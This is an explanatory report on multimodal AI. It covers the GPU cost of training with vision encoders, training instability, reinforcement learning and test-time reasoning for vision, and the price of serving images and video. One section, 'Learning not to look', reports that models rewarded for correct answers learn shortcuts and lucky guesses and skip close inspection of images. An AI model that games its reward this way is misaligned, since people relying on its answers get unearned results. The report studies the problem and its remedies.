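Images can make training more expensive even if the total number of tokens stays the same. A cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) that runs efficiently on text may be idle much of the time when it also runs a vision encoder. In 2024 this idle time could more than double the cost of training. By early 2026 two large developers reported training on images and text at about 90% of their text-only speed.

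### Why processors wait

A large language model doesn't fit on one GPU, so developers divide it among many. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next group. The training software splits each batch of data into microbatches so that all the stages can work at once, but a stage is still idle whenever it has to wait for another one.

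Once the pipeline is full, the slowest stage sets the pace. If K stages have equal numbers of GPUs and stage i needs time t_i for each microbatch, the share of GPU time wasted is

$$\text{idle share} = 1 - \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_K}{K \times t_{\max}}$$

Suppose a pipeline has four stages. The first contains the vision encoder and takes two seconds per microbatch, and the others take one second each. The pipeline then finishes a microbatch every two seconds, so three of the four stages are idle half the time, which wastes 37.5% of all GPU time. If the work were divided evenly, each stage would take 1.25 seconds, so the imbalance makes training use 1.6 times as much GPU time.

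A slow encoder wastes a larger share of GPU time in a longer pipeline. With ten stages, the waste would be 45%. An encoder that is too fast wastes much less, because only its own GPUs wait. If the first of the four stages took half a second, the waste would be 12.5%. *BigMac* (2026) points out that a slow encoder is especially wasteful at large scale, where most of the GPUs run the language model.

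Pipeline stages are fairly easy to balance for text, because a language model's layers are nearly identical and developers can pack text into sequences of equal length. Images are harder because their number and size vary. In the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese model that handles images, video and speech, the vision encoder did on average only about 2.5% as much arithmetic per microbatch as the language model during instruction tuning. But the encoder's load ranged from 0.08 to 400 trillion operations, a 5,000-fold difference, while the language model's varied by a factor of 2.4.

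The encoder's share can also be much larger. *MegaScale-Omni* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a one-billion-parameter encoder did about 30% of the arithmetic, alongside a 12-billion-parameter language model and a speech encoder. The mix of data can also change during training. One run at ByteDance, the company behind that paper, started with equal numbers of image and text samples and gradually added audio until audio made up 74% of the data. A division of GPUs that works well at the start of such a run may therefore be wrong by the end.

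Uneven samples also cause waiting outside the pipeline. Developers usually train several copies of a model on different samples and combine the results after each step. If one copy receives many large images, all the others have to wait for it.

### DistTrain and Optimus

*DistTrain* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured these losses with Megatron-LM, a widely used training program that treats an encoder as extra layers of the language model. Utilisation, the share of the GPUs' maximum arithmetic speed that goes into training, was as low as about 20%, compared with about 50% for text-only models.

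DistTrain gives each component of the model its own GPUs and runs short trials before training to determine how many each needs. It also reorders the samples within a batch to spread the image processing more evenly. In tests on up to 1,296 GPUs, utilisation reached 51.8–54.7%. Throughput, the amount of data processed per second, was 1.7 to 2.2 times that of Megatron-LM for models with 9 and 15 billion parameters. Reordering the samples added only 3–11%, so most of the gain came from dividing the GPUs better.

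For the largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, throughput rose by a factor of only 1.3. Utilisation rose by a factor of 1.2 to 54.7%, so Megatron-LM must already have been at about 45% for this model, rather than 20%. All the test models also included an image generator, which a VLM doesn't need, so a VLM might have lost less utilisation.

In *Optimus*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead used the idle time for encoder work. On a ByteDance training run with more than 3,000 GPUs, they found that about 48% of GPU time was idle. Most of this was not due to images. Exchanging data within layers took 11.2% of the time and combining results across copies of the model took 12.2%, and both also happen in text-only training. Waiting in the pipeline took 22.9%, but much of that came from filling and emptying the pipeline at each step, which also happens with text.

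Optimus puts part of the encoder on every GPU, so that any GPU can do encoder work when it would otherwise be idle. Many of these idle gaps last only about 0.3 milliseconds, but one layer of a large encoder takes 1.4 milliseconds, so Optimus breaks the layer into smaller operations. On 3,072 GPUs, with a 22-billion-parameter encoder and a 175-billion-parameter language model, utilisation rose from 28.5% to 34.6% and the time per step fell from 5.91 to 4.87 seconds.

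Dividing the layers more evenly among the stages, without filling the gaps, raised utilisation only to 28.7%. This suggests that most of Optimus's gain came from using time that would also have been idle when training a text-only model. The gain was also smaller with half as many GPUs and the same batch size, because there was less idle time to fill, and utilisation rose only from 31.6% to 34.4%.

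### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Several recent models use a simpler arrangement that keeps the encoder out of the language model's pipeline. At the start of each training step, all the GPUs share the work of encoding the images. The language model then trains on the resulting visual tokens and the text, with the GPUs arranged as they would be for text alone. Finally, the GPUs compute how the encoder's weights should change.

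LongCat-Flash-Omni kept over 90% of its text-only throughput this way. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives an efficiency of 90% relative to text-only training for a model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI, which developed the model, copied the whole encoder to every GPU and divided the images among the GPUs by image or patch count. To save memory, the system discards the encoder's intermediate results and recomputes them at the end of the step. The recomputation adds little work because the encoder is small. Neither report gives the number of GPUs alongside its efficiency figure.

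*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same three-part step for a model trained on 45 trillion tokens, with images included from the start. DeepSeek kept the encoder's weights almost entirely unchanged until the last phase of pre-training, which avoids most of the encoder's work at the end of each step. DeepSeek calculated that reading images from storage slows down only small models, because a large model spends so long computing on each token that the next images arrive in time.

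MegaScale-Omni is designed for data mixes that change during training. It splits long image samples among several GPUs, keeps short ones whole and spreads the encoder's work evenly through the language model's pipeline. On 64 to 512 GPUs, Xue and colleagues measured its throughput at 1.27 to 7.57 times that of four other systems, including Optimus. The largest gains came with image-heavy mixes, which some of the other systems handled very badly or could not fit in memory. The 7.57 figure therefore shows how poorly an unsuitable system can perform, and is of little use for comparing the hardware demands of images and text.

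Tests on synthetic data can overstate a system's performance. MegaScale-Omni had a 17% gap in utilisation between real and synthetic workloads. ByteDance uses the system on thousands of GPUs, where reordering the pipeline's microbatches saved about two thirds of the GPU hours on sequences of 512,000 tokens. A developer without the expertise to make such changes could still lose much more than a tenth of its GPU hours.

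#### Separate or shared GPUs

DistTrain gives the encoder its own GPUs, while most of the later systems run it on the language model's GPUs. *Heterogeneous Parallelism for Multimodal Large Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that the better choice depends on the encoder's size. Sharing GPUs worked better for encoders with one and three billion parameters. Separate GPUs became worthwhile once the encoder used so much memory that it limited how developers could arrange the language model.

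Researchers also disagree about whether the arrangement has to adapt during training. *Addressing Variable Heterogeneity in Distributed Multimodal Training with Entrain* (2026) argues that one fixed arrangement is enough if it suits the dataset's average mix and the software balances individual microbatches. This works only while the average stays the same, which it doesn't under ByteDance's changing recipes. The evaluation also used small language models, with one and three billion parameters.

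Removing the encoder would avoid much of the imbalance. But at the scales Chen and colleagues tested, models without an encoder needed extra compute that outweighed the 10% loss of efficiency at Moonshot AI. Turning images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary doesn't fully solve the problem. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model of this type whose pipeline stages still had unequal workloads, because the parts that handle different kinds of input and output took varying amounts of time. The model's developers had to rearrange the pipeline to compensate.

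### When training breaks down

A training run can also lose time by diverging, which means the loss rises instead of falling and usually doesn't recover. The developer then has to go back to an earlier saved version or start again. The best-known example is Chameleon, Meta's early-fusion model from 2024. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* reports that Chameleon's training diverged about 20% of the way through unless the team used a technique called QK-Norm.

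QK-Norm limits the scores that determine how the model divides attention among tokens. Each score is the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key, so if both vectors double in length, the score quadruples. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 receive 73% and 27% of the attention, but quadrupling the scores to 8 and 4 changes the split to 98% and 2%. Attention this concentrated can make training unstable, so QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the model multiplies them.

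Chameleon also used z-loss, which limits the scores for the next token by adding a penalty when they drift upwards together. The ordinary loss doesn't prevent this drift, because adding the same number to all of the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* probably overstates the difference from text when it treats these techniques as requirements specific to early fusion with a shared vocabulary. Moonshot AI trained the text-only Kimi K2 with QK-Clip, another way of limiting attention scores, before it added images. Instability also occurs in models with separate encoders. Xue and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the loss from the vision encoder early in a large run. A lower learning rate, meaning smaller changes to the weights at each step, reduced the jumps but made the final model worse, so the team restarted the run manually to get past them.

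MoE models have a further problem with balance, because their small networks, called experts, are usually spread over different GPUs. If too many image tokens go to a few experts, the GPUs that hold those experts delay the rest. Chen and colleagues found that visual tokens were distributed less evenly throughout training in models without an encoder than in models with one. Even when experts receive similar total numbers of tokens, some may receive too many image tokens and others too many text tokens. DeepSeek therefore balances the two kinds of token separately.

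Other remedies are at an earlier stage. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) links some of the trouble to unusually large signals early in mixed training and reduces it by changing how the weights are updated. The experiments used models with 400 and 600 million parameters, so the method may not help at commercial scale. DeepSeek's run of 45 trillion tokens is stronger evidence that developers can now keep mixed training stable, although that run started with an encoder DeepSeek had already trained.

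### From lost efficiency to months of delay

An efficiency loss multiplies the cost of a given amount of training by some factor f. If the compute available to a developer grows by a factor g each year, the time until the developer can afford the extra cost is

$$\text{delay in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln f}{\ln g}$$

If compute grows fourfold a year, then at 90% of text-only efficiency, f is 1/0.9, or 1.11, and the delay is 0.9 months. The growth rate is an assumption, so the table also shows the delay if compute only doubles each year.

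| Case | Cost factor | Delay if compute grows fourfold a year | Delay if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of text-only efficiency, as for Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| Four-stage example, 37.5% idle | 1.6 | 4.1 months | 8.1 months |
| 20% utilisation instead of 50%, the low end in *DistTrain* | 2.5 | 7.9 months | 15.9 months |

These delays apply to a developer that wants to do the same amount of useful training at the same point in its growth. A developer that already has enough GPUs can run them for longer instead. At 90% efficiency, a run that would take 90 days on text takes 100 days. If a failure 20% of the way through a 90-day run forces a complete restart, it adds 18 days.

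The hardware penalty could therefore have delayed some multimodal models by several months in 2024, but it now looks like a small constraint for developers with good training systems. It is also a poor explanation for slow progress over several years, because a constant penalty delays each model by the same amount without changing the rate of improvement. Only a growing penalty would slow that rate, and the published figures suggest that the penalty has shrunk. Developers reported these figures for their own systems, though, and the makers of the leading closed models may have had different results.

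The penalty could grow again if developers wanted much larger encoders. Feng and colleagues estimate that weights and training signals take about six bytes of memory per parameter. An encoder with 400 million parameters, about the size of the one Moonshot AI started from, needs 2.4 gigabytes, so every GPU can easily hold a full copy. The 22-billion-parameter encoder in the Optimus tests would need 132 gigabytes, but each GPU in those tests had 80. Developers would have to split the encoder across GPUs, which would bring back some of the coordination that simpler systems avoid.

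## Reinforcement learning, image tools and laboratory priorities

Pre-training teaches a model to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers first got large gains from this in mathematics and code. Gains in vision probably came later because visual tasks that a program can check are harder to make, and because a model can often earn the reward without looking closely at the picture.

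### Rewards for right answers

In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at the same question. A program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. A useful question must therefore have an answer that a program can check and be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

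Mathematics problems often have a numerical answer, and code can be tested. To check a model's answers about a photograph of a workbench, someone first has to record what is on the bench. Epoch AI's researchers had to assemble the furniture themselves, with some deliberate mistakes, to know the right answer for each of their 60 photographs. Xataka also describes models as easy to evaluate in mathematics or programming but hard to evaluate in vision or spatial reasoning.

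Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* is more optimistic about making visual tests. It describes laying out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelling them and asking models which step of the manual first uses each part. The best models scored around 40%. But reinforcement learning needs thousands of such questions, while a benchmark can consist of a few dozen.

Some visual tasks are easy to check automatically. A program can score a box around an object by its overlap with the true box, or inspect a computer's final state, as OSWorld does. Software that draws synthetic scenes can also supply the correct answer to any question about them. Object detection and computer use both improved quickly in 2026, as would be expected if developers had trained on such checks, but counting improved slowly even though it is just as easy to check. The leading laboratories disclose too little to confirm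 whether they trained this way.

### Learning not to look

Rewarding a model for correct answers also reinforces lucky guesses and shortcuts. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions correctly from a quick pass over the whole image, combined with general knowledge. When it first starts zooming, it often picks the wrong region, so it might get only 55% right with zoom. Training would then make it zoom less often, even if it could reach 80% by zooming with more practice.

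Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Starve to Perceive*, call the result "lazy perception". They cite earlier experiments in which models requested close-ups of an image but kept nearly the same accuracy when researchers replaced the close-ups with blank pictures. Their remedy is to make the first glance too blurred to be enough. During training, software shrinks every view to a limited number of visual tokens,

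$$B = \frac{\text{visual tokens in the original image}}{6.25}$$

with a minimum of 169 and a maximum of 1,337. A 1,008-by-1,008-pixel image normally takes 1,296 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, so its limit is 207, and each token covers 70 pixels per side instead of 28. The model can ask for any region, which the software cuts from the original image before applying the limit. A region about 400 pixels wide fits at full detail.

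The team first fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 7,000 worked examples of this kind of search. It then used reinforcement learning on 19,000 questions about high-resolution images, rewarding only exactly correct answers. The table gives overall scores on a set of benchmarks that require close inspection.

| Training | Full-resolution images | At most 256 tokens per view |
|---|---|---|
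| None, and no zoom tool | 52.53 | Not given |
| Fine-tuning with limited views | 58.95 | 46.60 |
| Same fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.48 | 51.54 |
| Same fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with limited views | 64.59 | 52.35 |

The complete method gained 12 points over the original model, but limiting the views during reinforcement learning accounts for only 0.11 of them. When the test also limited the views, the training limit added 0.81 points. It made the model zoom in more often without producing many more right answers. By the end of training, the model zoomed in on every attempt for about half of the questions, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

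Limited views mattered more during fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same examples with full-resolution images, it scored up to 7.8 points lower. Fine-tuning of some kind was also essential, because blurred images alone did not keep the model zooming in. When the team skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning with limited views, the model soon stopped zooming and answered from its language prior.

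Wu and colleagues also argue that models trained on full images learn only a superficial use of zoom. They point out that DeepEyes, one such model, scored 45.57 with limited views, below the untrained model's 52.53, but the untrained model had full images. When both had limited views, DeepEyes got 62.3% on V*, a test of finding small things in large photographs, and the untrained model got 29.3%, so training on full images had evidently taught DeepEyes a good deal about where to look. The clearest benefit of limiting the views may be faster training, since reinforcement learning on full images took 2.2 times as long.

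### More reasoning about the same picture

Test-time scaling means using more computation to answer a question without changing the model's weights. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tried nine such methods on 13 open models in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*. The simplest is to tell the model to think step by step. Another is to sample several such answers and keep the most common one. The table shows how these two methods affected a small and a larger model on visual mathematics (WeMath), visual logic (LogicVista) and questions about everyday scenes (RealWorldQA).

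| Benchmark and model | Immediate answer | Step by step | Most common of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.5% | 55.9% | 64.3% |
| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.0% | 79.4% | 80.4% |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-2B | 32.6% | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| RealWorldQA, Qwen3-VL-2B | 65.1% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| RealWorldQA, Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.3% | 74.6% | 77.9% |

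Extra reasoning helped greatly with mathematics and logic, but it hardly helped or did harm when the difficulty was in perceiving the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's RealWorldQA score fell from 69.7% to 49.7% when the model repeatedly tried to refine its own answer. Cutting the reasoning off at 300 tokens instead of 1,024 eliminated about half of that loss.

Sammani and colleagues conclude that small models gain the most from voting. This holds on WeMath but not on LogicVista, where voting added 24 points for the larger model in the table and 14 for the smaller one. They also explain that some earlier studies found no benefit because their older models often ignored the instruction to reason and simply answered.

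The results on perception are probably weak because the model extracts the visual information it uses early in its reasoning. When Sammani and colleagues deleted the visual tokens after about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy barely changed. From then on, the model relied on the text it had generated and the visual information it had already extracted, so an early misreading could carry through to the answer.

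Osaka and colleagues describe a case where this becomes a problem. A model correctly says that a yellow star is in the lower left of a picture, and is then asked how many green objects are in that corner. Nothing it has written gives the colours. In their tests, the model no longer needed the image after receiving a text that listed the colours, but still needed it when the same list left them out.

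These results may understate what closed models gain from reasoning, because the open models tested were limited to 1,024 tokens per response and had no special training in long reasoning. Sammani and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in GPT-5.2, whose perception scores still fell in some cases.

### Looking again with image tools

A model can get another view of an image by writing a command to crop, enlarge or rotate it, which software then carries out. The vision encoder processes the result, and the new visual tokens join the sequence before the model continues reasoning. Shrinking the photographed A4 page to 896 pixels left a small letter only 4.5 pixels tall. If the model requests a region a quarter of the page's height, the same letter is about 18 pixels tall, although cropping can't add detail that the camera didn't record.

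OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced this ability in o3 and o4-mini, released that April. The models did this as part of their ordinary reasoning, without calling separate specialist models. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V*, while Wu and colleagues list 62.8% for GPT-4o and 79.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI also reported large gains on every perception benchmark it tried.

OpenAI also reported that the models sometimes made long series of unnecessary crops, still misread images, and could approach the same problem differently on different tries, sometimes reaching wrong answers.

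Academic groups trained open models to do something similar. DeepEyes learned to zoom through reinforcement learning alone, while Pixel Reasoner and Chain-of-Focus began with fine-tuning on synthetic examples. All three scored 83–86% on V* in Wu and colleagues' tests, compared with 71.2% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the hard part of VisualProbe, another search test, none exceeded 39%.

*SPARC* (2026) disputes how much of the benefit comes from zooming during free-form reasoning. It accepts that more image tokens should help a model perceive detail, but argues that the long, loosely organised reasoning around the crops does little for perception and can lead to hallucinations. It proposes separating perception from reasoning. Its argument is compatible with the gains on V*, because the earlier crop-and-zoom experiment showed that training a model to use a tool can also improve its unaided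 perception.

### What caused the gains of 2026?

Leading models improved sharply at several visual tasks in 2026. Higher input resolution, more visual and computer-use training, better tools and stronger general reasoning could each have contributed. The closed laboratories publish little about how they trained these models, so outsiders can only infer from scores how much each factor mattered.

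#### Tools and resolution

New tools do not appear to be the main cause of the gains, because scores also rose when new tools were not a factor. On Epoch AI's furniture photographs, the best score rose from 28% to 80% although every model had the same tools, including zoom. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of finding controls in screenshots, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by almost 16 points without any tools. Better use of the same tools could explain part of the furniture result, but not the ScreenSpot-Pro result.

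Changes to the surrounding software can still be decisive in particular systems. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with an improved version, which let it send several commands at once.

Higher resolution should help most with small details in large pictures. It may have helped on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the controls are often tiny. It is a weaker explanation for the furniture results, because the zoom tool already gave the older models access to fine detail.

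More pixels can also cause trouble. Skalski (2026), in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, reports that Sol sometimes drew boxes in neat rows unrelated to the objects in the picture. OpenAI confirmed to his company, Roboflow, that the model becomes less stable on images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, especially with little reasoning. Shrinking or cropping the image is the most practical fix.

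#### Reasoning and visual training

Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, tested OpenAI's models on its own benchmark, which it had not yet released. It measured object detection with mAP@50, a score out of 100 that rises as a model finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. The overlap threshold is again an IoU of 0.5. Terra and Luna are cheaper versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Object detection (mAP@50) | Counting |
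|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.8 | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.3 | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.7 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 73.0% |

The jump in detection more likely came from something the three models share than from stronger general reasoning. The shared cause could be training on boxes and coordinates or a new way of processing images. If reasoning were the cause, Luna, the cheapest model, should have gained much less than Sol, the best one, but Luna gained 29.5 points and Sol 32.4. On counting, Luna gained 1.3 points and Sol 8.1, so the strength of the model seems to matter much more there.

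Part of the jump in detection could be due to the coordinate format. A VLM writes the coordinates of each box as text, and asking for them in the wrong format lowered the GPT-5.6 models' scores by about 15 points. If GPT-5.5 was equally sensitive and was tested in the wrong format, its true score would be closer to 29 than 14. The gain would still be about 17 points.

In OpenAI's launch figures, Sol and Astra scored almost the same on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, at 60.9 and 61.2. But on transcribing string quartets from sheet music, the score rose from 0.19 for Sol to 0.84 for Astra, out of a perfect 1. Music had been GPT-5's weakest subject on the image half of SEAM in 2025. Such a large change in one narrow skill looks more like the result of relevant training than of better reasoning. OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but doesn't say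 whether this included musical scores.

Reasoning improved in some areas between the two models, though the index hardly changed. Sol scored 83.0% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and Astra scored 97.6%. Such an improvement could well have helped with furniture assembly, where a model has to work out which steps the builder has completed.

Robotics shows the limits of reasoning more clearly. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines how Astra briefly came top of RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that require knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with tasks that require precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. Specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. This evidence is indirect, because precise manipulation depends on control as well as vision,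 but it fits the test-time scaling results.

Reasoning is therefore a plausible cause of the gains on visual logic and furniture inspection. Targeted training better explains the gains on detection, sheet music and probably finding controls on a screen. No published experiment separates the two effects in a leading closed model. Separating them would require comparing versions of the same model with and without the extra visual training.

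### What developers chose to train

Differences between companies also give some evidence about training. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro in OpenAI's comparison, more than ten points above Sol. But it scored only 31.1 on object detection in photographs in tests by Rasheed and colleagues, while Astra and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max scored above 85. Both tasks require a model to write coordinates for something it sees. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic trained heavily for computer use and much less for drawing boxes around objects, though Anthropic has not said so. Using the same instructions for all the models may also have put Fable 5 at a disadvantage, because the coordinate format can greatly affect scores.

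Kimi K3 lags by about seven months on furniture, compared with about 4.4 months in general. This could mean that Moonshot AI put less effort into vision than its American competitors did, although it published two vision benchmarks in 2026, which suggests some interest in the subject.

Kimi K3 also lags on some tasks that involve no images. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index, close to Fable 5's 60 and Sol's 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that the model scored about 39% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. Its weakness on furniture may therefore come partly from difficulty with long, demanding problems of any kind.

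Models from one company can also differ more than models from different companies. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% on reading specialised professional charts, GPT-6 Astra scored 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3%. GPT-6 Sol, from the same family as Astra, scored 53.6%. OpenAI's priorities can't explain that 17-point gap unless they differed between the two models. Chart reading seems to resemble counting, where the stronger model is also well ahead, rather than detection, where the whole GPT-5.6 family improved together.

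The clearest sign of a developer's priorities is whether its model accepts images at all. In September 2026, IT之家 noted that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 did not. DeepSeek, at least, can't have lacked the technology, because it trained V4.1-Flash on images from the start that same year. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence of how hard vision is, and so is a very low score on a task that a company may not have trained for. GPT-5.5's score of 13.8 on detection could have been mistaken for a basic limit of VLMs, but OpenAI's next family of models more than tripled it.

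## The cost and delay of serving images and video

After training a vision-language model, a developer has to run it at a price and speed that users will accept. Each image adds computation before the model writes its first word and takes up memory until the answer is finished. One photograph adds little to a modern server's load, but a few minutes of detailed video can add a great deal.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

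A language model answers in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole input, including the visual tokens and the question. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. Prefill handles many tokens at once, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the GPUs can do arithmetic. Decoding fetches the model's weights from memory for every new token, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the memory can deliver data.

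The server avoids rereading the input at every step by keeping a KV cache, a memory of results for each token. In every layer, the cache holds a key, which later tokens use to decide how much attention to pay to this one, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The memory per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

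where the 2 counts the key and the value, and each head is a separate set of them. The largest Qwen2.5-VL has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of dimension 128. At two bytes per number, one token takes 327,680 bytes. The 1,296 visual tokens of a 1,008-by-1,008-pixel image therefore take about 425 megabytes, and a minute of video at one such frame per second takes about 25.5 gigabytes.

Suppose the server has four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The model's 72 billion parameters fill 144 gigabytes, which leaves 176 for everything else. That is enough for about 414 users with one image each, but only six users with a minute of video each. The server costs the same to run in both cases, so each video user costs much more to serve. Reducing each frame to 256 tokens, the number Gemma 3 uses, would raise the video limit to 34 users.

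Video also lengthens prefill. Reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so if the server sustains two quadrillion operations per second, it reads the image in about 0.09 seconds. The minute of video takes 60 times as long, or 5.6 seconds. Attention among the video's 77,760 tokens adds about four seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for a single image.

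### What an image costs

OpenAI charges for images as input tokens. According to OpenAI's guide to image input, as of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra covers an image of W by H pixels with patches 32 pixels wide and multiplies their number by 1.2:

$$\text{tokens} = \left\lceil 1.2 \times \left\lceil \frac{W}{32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{H}{32} \right\rceil \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The 1,008-pixel square needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which count as 1,229 tokens. At the $10 per million input tokens that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, the image costs 1.2 cents. The token count is the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the price is $4 per million, so the image costs about half a cent.

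Larger pictures can cost far more, depending on a setting called "detail". "Low" shrinks the picture to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, "high" allows up to 2,500 patches, and "original" normally keeps the full size. The table shows the results for a phone photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels.

| Model | Detail | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 231 | 0.2 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | Up to 3,000 | Up to 3.0 cents |
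| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 14,364 | 14.4 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 14,364 | 5.7 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | Up to 12,000 | Up to 6.0 cents |

All three models use "original" when the developer doesn't choose a setting, so by default an unedited phone photograph sent to Astra costs about 60 times as much as it would at the lowest setting. In a photograph of a whole A4 page, the smallest letters would be less than three pixels tall at "low" and about nine at "high". OpenAI recommends "original" for reading text, finding small objects and using computers.

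OpenAI rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches after any resizing, so the most expensive image Astra accepts costs 36 cents at the standard rate. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture 6,000 pixels square would need 35,344 patches at full size, so the developer has to shrink it or choose the "high" setting.

#### Prices fall while token counts rise

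Older models used far fewer tokens for the same photograph. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o, the picture shrinks to 1,024 by 768 pixels and counts as 765 tokens, about a nineteenth of Astra's default. Anthropic has also raised its limits. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, used about 1,600 tokens, or roughly half a cent, for each of the largest images it processed without shrinking. Roboflow reports that Claude Opus 4.7 accepts pictures up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and uses about one token per 750 pixels. The phone photograph would then take about 6,600 tokens, and Roboflow warns that the model's new tokenizer can add up to 35%.

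The price per token has meanwhile fallen quickly. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, as $8 per million tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra cost in September. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, so a similar level of general ability became five times cheaper in under three months. The index is not a vision test, however, and Sol may not match GPT-6 Astra on images. If the new models count image tokens as the old ones did, the phone photograph costs 11.5 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.9 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol.

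#### Video as a series of images

GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept video files, so a developer has to send individual frames. Sending one 1,008-by-1,008-pixel frame per second uses 73,740 tokens per minute of video, which costs 74 cents. Once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, after about three minutes and 40 seconds of video, OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request, so ten minutes would cost $14.75. Slightly more than 14 minutes would fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text and images it can handle at once.

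Choosing "low" detail cuts each frame to 308 tokens and the price to 18 cents per minute of video. OpenAI's cap of 1,500 images per request then becomes the limit, allowing 25 minutes of video at one frame per second. Sampling ten frames per second to follow quick movements would cost at least ten times as much.

#### The answer can cost more than the image

Astra's output, including any reasoning, costs $50 per million tokens, five times as much as its input. The square image's 1,229 tokens cost the same as 246 tokens of output. If Astra reasons for 10,000 tokens about this image, the reasoning costs 50 cents and the image costs 1.2 cents.

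Object detection can require a lot of output even without much reasoning. A VLM writes each bounding box as text, so its response grows with the number of objects. Skalski points out that the risk of missing or duplicating objects also grows. If each egg in a tray of 100 takes 20 tokens, the full list takes 2,000 tokens and costs ten cents.

Measured costs per task vary even more than image prices. On the scientific images in VIALS-AA, Artificial Analysis found that the average task cost two cents with GPT-6 Luna and $1.77 with Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% at six cents per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% at about 30 times that cost. These differences come partly from token prices and partly from how the models work. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol for nearly the same score.

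Looking at an image again also adds input tokens. In the protein-gel task, the original picture was 412 by 409 pixels, or 203 tokens under OpenAI's default rules. Astra enlarged each side fourfold, and the result would count as 3,245 tokens, 16 times as many, although it contains no new detail. The enlargement may still have been worthwhile, because it spreads the same marks over more patches, and OpenAI advises enlarging small text.

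### Using fewer visual tokens

Many visual tokens describe empty wall or sky, so discarding them can save money. Much of the work on this began with FastV, a 2024 method that keeps all the visual tokens through the language model's first two layers, then drops the half that receive the least attention. In its original tests, FastV cut the arithmetic for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 by 45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on a range of image and video tasks.

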